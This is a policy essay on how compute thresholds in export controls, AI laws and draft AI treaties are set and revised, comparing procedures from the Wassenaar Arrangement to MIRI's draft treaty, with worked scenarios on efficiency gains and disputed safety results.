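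Consensus worked well for a long time. The members revised the lists every year, and in 2005 the United States and Japan needed only eight months to get unanimous approval for the new unit. The group raised the computer threshold again in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records the 2015 increase. Most members with computer companies stood to gain from a higher threshold, which made a veto less likely.

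The delay was often longer at home, though the new formula took less than five months to get from the December 2005 meeting into American rules. After the 2009 meeting, the president didn't send Congress the required report until 7 February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. After the 2021 meeting, the report went to Congress on 13 January 2023, and the new threshold of 70 weighted teraflops took effect on 14 March. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) says the members had chosen a level with enough room for a few years' growth, so the 15-month delay did little harm. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, a compute limit delayed that long would be about four times too high when it took effect.

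Congress's 60-day wait was only a small part of that delay. A compute treaty could avoid the rest by giving governments a fixed number of days to put a new limit into national rules. If they missed the deadline, the limit would apply automatically. Some countries would need to pass a law in advance for this.

Governments that wanted looser rules could get around the shared threshold. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold under a separate supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In March 2002 the multilateral threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS, according to the Federal Register (2002), but the United States let companies send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China without applying for a licence. If a compute treaty left governments equally free to grant exceptions, they would not share a common limit in practice.

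Consensus among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement became much harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They still agreed on some changes that December, and the United States adopted these in October 2023 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). But Western governments say Russia has blocked many of the new controls they want.

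They have responded by acting outside the group. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and exempted exports to many countries with equivalent rules. The European Union added similar items to its own list in 2025. This works reasonably well because companies in the countries that agree make most of the equipment. If the country blocking a lower compute limit had large data centres of its own, the others could impose the lower limit only on themselves, though they might also stop selling that country chips.

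### Who can change the thresholds in AI laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold for AI models, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order required the Commerce Secretary to consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the head of national intelligence, define new technical conditions for reporting, and update them regularly.

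In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10^26. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the department's power to change the threshold, which it had held for almost 15 months without using. An executive can delegate this kind of power quickly, but a successor can withdraw it as soon as he takes office, as Trump did on his first day.

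Most of the later laws put the number in a statute, which is harder to remove.

| Rule | Training threshold | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | The president |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | European Commission | European Parliament or Council |
| California SB 1047 (never became law) | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Government Operations Agency | The same agency | A board of appointed members |
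| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Department of Technology or any legislator | Legislature | The governor, unless two thirds of each house override |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Any legislator | Legislature | The governor, unless two thirds of each house override |

These laws mostly require developers of models above a threshold to report, test or take safety precautions. None of them prohibits such models. California's and New York's most demanding rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

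**The European Union** has the most developed procedure. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Article 51(3) requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to change that number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Scholefield and colleagues name the EU AI Office as the body responsible. The office is part of the Commission and would probably prepare the change.

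Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states before it adopts a change. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so no single government has a veto. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

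If progress is threefold a year, three to six months of scrutiny would leave a compute limit 1.3 to 1.7 times too high, not counting the time needed to prepare the change. Three to six months is quick for a procedure that lets elected politicians intervene. But the EU's members already share a parliament, a court and a large body of law. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a procedure in which neither could block a change alone.

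The Commission also has less need to revise its threshold than a treaty body would, because it can make exceptions. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. A treaty body could make similar exceptions for finished models, but under a prohibition, an exception for an unexpectedly capable model would come too late because the model would already have been trained.

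The laws also differ in what computation they count. The EU total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data and to tune the model after the main run. Published estimates usually cover only the main run. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore differ in strictness, and an official who can revise the counting rules can make a law stricter or looser without changing the threshold.

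**California** first tried to delegate changes to the computation threshold through SB 1047, which would have had the Government Operations Agency update it by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for further training of an existing model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could miss dangerous smaller ones.

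SB 53, which he signed a year later, leaves the decision with the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027, an ordinary law would take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendations were due. At threefold annual progress, a compute limit would become three times too high over that year.

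**New York's** legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a larger covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed one way around a training threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so the legislature can change it only by passing another law.

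South Korea uses a simpler form of delegation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the government set the compute threshold for certain safety duties by presidential decree, which it can change without a vote in parliament. The current threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A treaty party might do well to adopt new limits at home this way, if its law allowed the decree only to follow the treaty.

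It is too early to say that any of these procedures has failed. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and California's first recommendations are not yet due. Still, the official thresholds have not changed, although AI developers have improved their methods every year since 2023.

### A threshold that would have moved by itself

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold could change without a new decision.

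The rule applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It left out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better for free. If training computation is the measure of power, the threshold works like this:

L = max(10^26, C_open)

C_open is the computation used to train the most powerful open model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the licence threshold would rise to that number. Officials wouldn't have to forecast progress or agree on a new threshold, though they might have to find out how the developer trained the model.

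The threshold could never fall below 10^26, so the formula did not protect against drift. It also let whoever published the strongest open model, possibly a company in a rival country, control the threshold. A company that wanted fewer export controls could have helped raise the threshold by releasing a powerful open model.

The formula would work even worse in a prohibition. Any limit tied to the largest model so far stays the same as long as everyone obeys it. It would rise only if somebody trained a prohibited model and published it, which would make similar models legal for everyone else. A formula tied to the least compute needed to pass a fixed test by permitted means avoids this, because it excludes models that breach the limit.

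The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. There is therefore no record of whether the automatic threshold would have worked.

### Raising a threshold is easier than lowering it

An outdated export threshold covers too many ordinary computers, so manufacturers lose sales and lobby the government for a higher number. As algorithms improve, by contrast, an outdated compute limit covers too few dangerous models, and developers gain from delays in updating it. The companies that pushed for frequent revision of export thresholds would lose the most from frequent tightening of a compute limit.

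Governments also used the wide availability of fast computers as a reason to stop controlling them. The 2006 rule cut the expected number of licence applications by 90 per cent, although that was only six applications in six months. Under a compute treaty, the spread of cheap methods for training dangerous models would be a reason to tighten the limit. If drafters copied the export-control test, the limit would rise as more people learned to build the systems it was meant to prevent.

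As training runs keep growing, companies and officials with too much paperwork may want existing AI thresholds raised, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower them. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act allows either change. A regulator that wants to focus on a few leading companies could raise its threshold while a treaty body lowers its limit in response to the same evidence.

The best example of tightening comes from newer US controls on AI chips. The original rule, introduced in October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which put them just outside the rule. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the test of connection speed and set a lower performance threshold for chips that pack a lot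 of computing into a small area.

The new rule was an "interim final rule", which lets officials put restrictions into effect while still collecting comments. Even so, it came a year after the original, and by then Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips. The United States tightened the controls without China's consent and over the objections of an American company. A treaty body could also tighten a compute limit before consulting, but only if the parties had already agreed to let it.

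A government that sets its own threshold can also loosen it quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China its H200, a chip well above the 2023 threshold, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Under a treaty that barred unilateral exceptions, a government would need the other parties' agreement to permit a larger training run. Their vetoes would slow tightening, but would also make an exception like the H200 deal much harder.

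## Draft AI treaties: how each would revise its limit

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the main proposals for AI treaties and found that drafters generally expect to revise their thresholds. They disagree about who should make the revisions. One draft gives this power to a yearly conference, and other proposals give it to boards of experts. In the most detailed draft, a single official can lower the compute limit the same day, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

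### A yearly conference in Geneva

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's prohibition. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, parties would require developers to show that they follow safety rules. The often-cited figure of 10^21 is therefore the threshold for regulation, not prohibition.

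The parties would meet in Geneva to review the limit one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that. The drafters expect the limit to come down as algorithms improve, but they included no voting rule or amendment clause. Under the general law of treaties, a change would bind only the parties that accepted it, and some of those might first need approval from their legislatures. Even if the conference agreed that 10^24 was too high, developers in countries that had not yet accepted a lower limit could lawfully keep using the old one, possibly for years.

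The parties also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency would research very powerful AI and how to control it. It could lift the prohibition once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The people who wanted to build such systems would therefore also decide whether doing so was safe. A treaty should probably give the building and the safety decision to different organisations.

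Article II makes the limit harder to tighten because it requires parties to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above the limit, as well as their development. Suppose the conference cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company that had legally trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could no longer own it, so every such company would lobby against the cut. Governments would also have to find downloaded copies of the newly prohibited models. The institute's draft avoids both problems by restricting new training and allowing existing models to stay in use.

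The counting rule also needs revision. The 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this definition would exclude most modern training, which uses less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

### One official, thirty days and two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has produced two versions of its treaty, with the same compute limit and the same emergency power. The Director-General, who heads the technical staff, can change the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts for 30 days. The Director-General can also use this power to change the size of the chip clusters that people may keep outside monitored facilities, and to redraw the boundaries of banned research.

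The versions differ on what happens next. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It lets a change continue after 30 days only if a 15-member Executive Council approves. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. If it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could keep a lower limit in force over the objections of both the United States and China.

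Scher and colleagues replaced this council with one that starts with only the United States and China. A change lapses after 30 days unless both approve it. They argue that the agreement is more flexible if fewer governments have to consent to a change, and that the two leading AI powers would have an outsized say anyway. Their reasoning is fair up to a point, but the new council can't keep a change in force over an American or Chinese objection, as the earlier one could.

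The rules for non-urgent changes are less clear. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes and the council needs consensus for its own decisions, so a change seems to need both powers' approval. But under Article IV the technical body "may modify" the limit, and under Article XIV it can change definitions and methods subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands until one power vetoes it.

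Whether silence blocks or allows a change matters because governments are often busy and reluctant to take responsibility. If silence blocks it, an American or Chinese leader can stop a cut to the compute limit by never acting on it. If silence allows it, the leader has to veto the cut openly, after the technical staff have explained the danger. The treaty then also needs a deadline for vetoes, which the draft lacks. Without one, a government could cancel a cut years after everyone had adjusted to it.

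In the commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues write that relaxing the limit would take consensus in the council, and that they want technical details to change quickly and be reviewed more slowly afterwards. They seem to want tightening to be easy and relaxing to be hard, but a government that opposed a cut could find support in Article III for blocking it.

The emergency power also has gaps. The United States and China each have a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and Article III doesn't clearly suspend it during the 30 days. If the veto applies, an emergency cut lasts only until one of them objects. If it doesn't, the Director-General might reissue the same order every month. The council can recall the Director-General only by consensus, so either country could protect one it liked. Either could also block a successor when the four-year term ended, which might leave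 nobody to make an emergency cut.

The inspection rules give each government more power over the limit than the drafters perhaps intended. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every monitored run, so either government could refuse all of them. The compute limit would still be 10^24 on paper, but nobody could lawfully train anything above 10^22. Either government can therefore tighten the rules for everyone without the other's consent, but needs that consent to relax them. This protects well against drift if at least one government is worried about it. It also lets a government angry about tariffs stop the other's AI companies from training new models, and the other could retaliate in the same way.

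Other countries would have very little say. The two powers can amend any article by agreeing between themselves, and the amendment takes effect for every party. The rest may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A country that objects to a new limit can leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still sabotage or, as a last resort, attack facilities that they believe are working on superintelligence. On those terms, few countries would leave over a limit they disliked, and some would surely hesitate to join.

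### Boards of experts

Some proposals leave governments out of most revisions. One set of rules that circulated online has a monitoring threshold and a compute limit that both rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule. A neutral international board of experts can vote to lower them when somebody discovers a more efficient way to train models. The increases are daily because developers might otherwise jump straight to much larger models when a pause ended.

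That is a sensible worry, but the schedule moves the limit in the wrong direction if the board does nothing. If the daily rise were 0.1 per cent, the limit would grow by 44 per cent a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, developers at the limit could after one year do what would have taken 4.3 times the original limit. The board would have to keep voting for cuts to keep the treaty as strict as it was at the start, so a divided or understaffed board would let it loosen quickly.

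The same rules count computation most strictly. A model's total includes the computation that went into any earlier model it builds on, and into any model that wrote some of its training text, back to September 2021. This stops a developer from getting under the limit by training a small model to imitate a large one. Less precise operations count for slightly less, with an 8-bit multiplication counted as 1 and a 32-bit one as 1.3.

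Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want a panel of experts to revise the limit regularly, with regulators who can act quickly on its advice. They suggest that the panel give models a broad set of capability tests, and adjust the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This would work much like a formula tied to a fixed set of tests, except that people would make the final decision.

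Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Using the tests to adjust the limit is more reasonable, since comparing two models' general ability is much easier than proving that one of them is harmless. Even so, they would keep a substantial safety margin until the tests improve, and they leave open which tests to use.

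The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would have AI safety institutes set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count computation. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Developers could exceed the threshold if they passed audits, but governments would pause a project if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. An outdated threshold would do less damage here than in a treaty that prohibits exceeding it, provided that it is low enough to cover the dangerous models.

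National institutes can probably share tests and results easily. Agreeing on a politically sensitive number is harder, because each institute answers to its own government. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

A standing board can revise a limit faster than a conference of governments can. Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months, which a board could manage but I doubt any conference could.

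### A five-year term

Finke's proposal would relax the limit through a series of gradual increases. It has no procedure for lowering the limit, although Finke accepts that models would keep improving under a fixed one. The new organisation would propose conditions during the five-year term and, once the parties had accepted them, judge whether developers had met them.

Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough, but expects governments to resist. One government might worry mostly about unemployment, another about AI systems that escape control. Governments might also be more or less cautious than the experts. If the council had to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, it would have to settle all these disagreements with one number. The council could more easily answer a narrower question, such as whether researchers had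 solved a list of problems the parties had chosen in advance.

The two most recent drafts also treat departures differently. Finke would let parties leave on four months' notice, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly catch up and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, so that inspectors have time to remove the departing country's chips. A government that dislikes a new limit could realistically threaten to leave under the four-month rule, but the 12-month rule mostly removes that threat.

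### A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency

If a researcher publishes a training method that cuts the computation needed for any capability tenfold, the parties have to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP to keep prohibiting models with the same capabilities.

| Draft | Who can lower the limit | How soon | If they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | The yearly conference, or later an agency | Up to a year, plus any ratification | Parties that reject the cut keep 10^24 |
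| If Anyone Builds It | Director-General, then a council of 15 | The same day, with approval needed within 30 days | A majority of the council decides |
| Scher and colleagues | Director-General, then the United States and China | The same day, with approval needed within 30 days | The limit returns to 10^24 |
| Rules with a daily rise | Board of experts | Quickly, but with no fixed number of days | The limit keeps rising |
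| Finke | The parties, by amending the treaty | No set time | The limit stays until the treaty ends |

The institute's two versions would clearly change the limit fastest, but a temporary cut mostly makes honest developers wait. Under the later version, a company would probably have to halt a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP already under way. If either power then refused to extend the cut, the company could ask the technical staff for permission to resume the run a month later.

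The later version's whitelist of approved techniques would help more. The new method wouldn't be on it, so no monitored run could use it even if the limit stayed at 10^24. The technical body could add the method only if neither veto was used. Disagreement between the two powers would therefore keep the treaty strict, whereas with the emergency cut it would leave the treaty looser. If drafters can copy only one feature of this treaty, the whitelist is a better choice than the 30-day power.

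The whitelist doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP. After the tenfold gain, such a run could do what previously took 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21 FLOP, but the 16 H100 chips that people may keep outside monitored facilities would reach that limit in about 17 hours. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

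The largest permitted cluster would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to one or two. The treaty would then cover owners who had spent perhaps $50,000 on chips, instead of $500,000. When the treaty starts, owners of large clusters get 120 days to move them into monitored facilities, so a 30-day emergency order would expire before most of the newly covered owners had moved anything. Enforcement also limits how low the threshold can go in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the threshold falls, finding undeclared facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

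All of this assumes that somebody publishes the method. Article XIII of the institute's later draft lets the technical body test models from declared runs to see whether the limits need revising. But those tests wouldn't reveal a secret laboratory's method, and none of the boards or conferences in the table could respond to it.

### A safety result that one power doubts

Suppose American researchers publish a technique that they say keeps much larger models under control. The United States wants to raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP, but China isn't convinced.

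China could have good reasons to doubt the technique. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. But China could also express doubt because a higher limit would help whoever was ahead, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Other governments would struggle to tell honest doubt from a bargaining position.

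Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China's veto keeps the limit at 10^24. The technical body can exempt particular activities it considers safe, but China can veto exemptions too. The United States could leave the treaty, but only after giving up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but these aren't in the treaty's articles, so China could refuse forever without breaking a promise. A government that joined expecting the limit to rise eventually would be relying on its rival's goodwill.

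If Anyone Builds It has the opposite problem, because a majority of its 15-member council could approve an increase proposed by the Director-General even if China voted against it. China could then withdraw, but that wouldn't make it any safer from a dangerous American model. Withdrawal helps only governments that want to train with more compute, so a government that wants everyone to use less needs a veto over increases much more than the other side needs a veto over cuts. I think this is the best argument for having different rules for increases and cuts.

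Finke's five-year term favours the country that wants to relax the limit. If this disagreement kept the parties from accepting any conditions, the limit would not change at first. But as the term neared its end, the United States could threaten to let the treaty lapse, and China might accept weak conditions to save it. If the parties had already accepted the conditions, the new organisation would decide whether the technique met them, and China's doubts would matter only if the organisation shared them.

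Under the treaty with the Geneva conference, the agency can raise the limit on its own judgement once it exists. Until then, the United States has to persuade the conference to raise it, or give six months' notice and leave. Under the rules with a daily rise, a supermajority of the experts and every party must agree before anyone may exceed the limit, so China could stop a particular American run. But China couldn't stop the scheduled rise of 0.1 per cent a day, which would bring the limit to 10^25 in a little over six years whether or not anybody had confirmed that the technique worked.

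Some drafters would let a joint international laboratory go above the limit while companies stay below it. Scholefield and colleagues describe one plan in which only the laboratory may build models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two powers could then test a disputed safety technique together. But if nobody knows whether a model of that size is safe, building it is dangerous even if a joint laboratory does it. Scholefield and colleagues leave this exemption out of their own treaty. Finke sees some merit in a joint project but thinks it would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than some of its members.

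It would help if the two countries agreed on what counts as good evidence before anyone had a result to defend. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks matter and which methods look promising, and expects their answers to contradict each other for now but also to show some unexpected agreement.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a long halt argue that a short one might be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might not be good enough at it, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. They would rather prepare for a halt of decades, and say that world leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable. But their own draft would make that harder, because either power could keep the restrictions in place after everyone else had decided to end them.

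Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Officials would track chips and researchers, and the Director-General could widen the ban on research overnight. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might hold power that nobody could check. They suggest narrow legal authority and more transparency as safeguards. Their argument depends on the case that superintelligence is coming, and a reader who thinks it is far off will see a large increase in government power for little benefit.

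Other critics think the treaty is too lenient because countries keep their chips. A government that decided to ignore the compute limit could soon start a very large run, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues concede that they may not have struck the best balance. Their draft lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on inspections and the threat of force to deter cheating. Keeping the chips makes it more important to revise the limit quickly, because if the limit is too high for a few months, developers have time to use the chips for runs that a lower limit would have banned.

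The drafters don't claim that their drafts are finished. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that they aren't policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues also say that three years between review conferences may be too long. Unclear wording about vetoes is forgivable in a draft, and negotiators could fix it in a few sentences once they had decided which government should be able to block which decisions.

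### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has publicly backed a cap on training computation, and their statements about international authority over AI differ. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. That administration would be very unlikely to let a Director-General or a council majority decide what American companies may train. It might conceivably accept a body if it could veto every lasting decision.

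China has been friendlier to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN talks on creating one for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But Chinese officials have mostly presented these proposals as ways to coordinate rules and give developing countries access to the technology. They have also stressed national sovereignty and objected to American restrictions on chips. The proposals do not include letting foreign inspectors approve Chinese training runs.

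The institute's earlier draft, with its elected council members and a vote for every party, seems closer to what China says it wants. The later draft, with two vetoes and no role for the United Nations in choosing the limit, should be easier for the United States to accept. China might well prefer the later draft too once real restrictions were at stake, since it would gain a veto over American training that no other country had. But it would then have to justify the lack of a vote to the developing countries it claims to speak for.

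The talks that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 are still far from a treaty like any of these drafts. Scher and colleagues propose reaching one in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and share information. The two governments could use these stages to practise revising a limit. They might start by agreeing on how to count training computation and on a threshold for telling each other about large runs, and then revise that threshold every few months. A mistake would do little harm, and each government would learn how the other behaves when the evidence changes.
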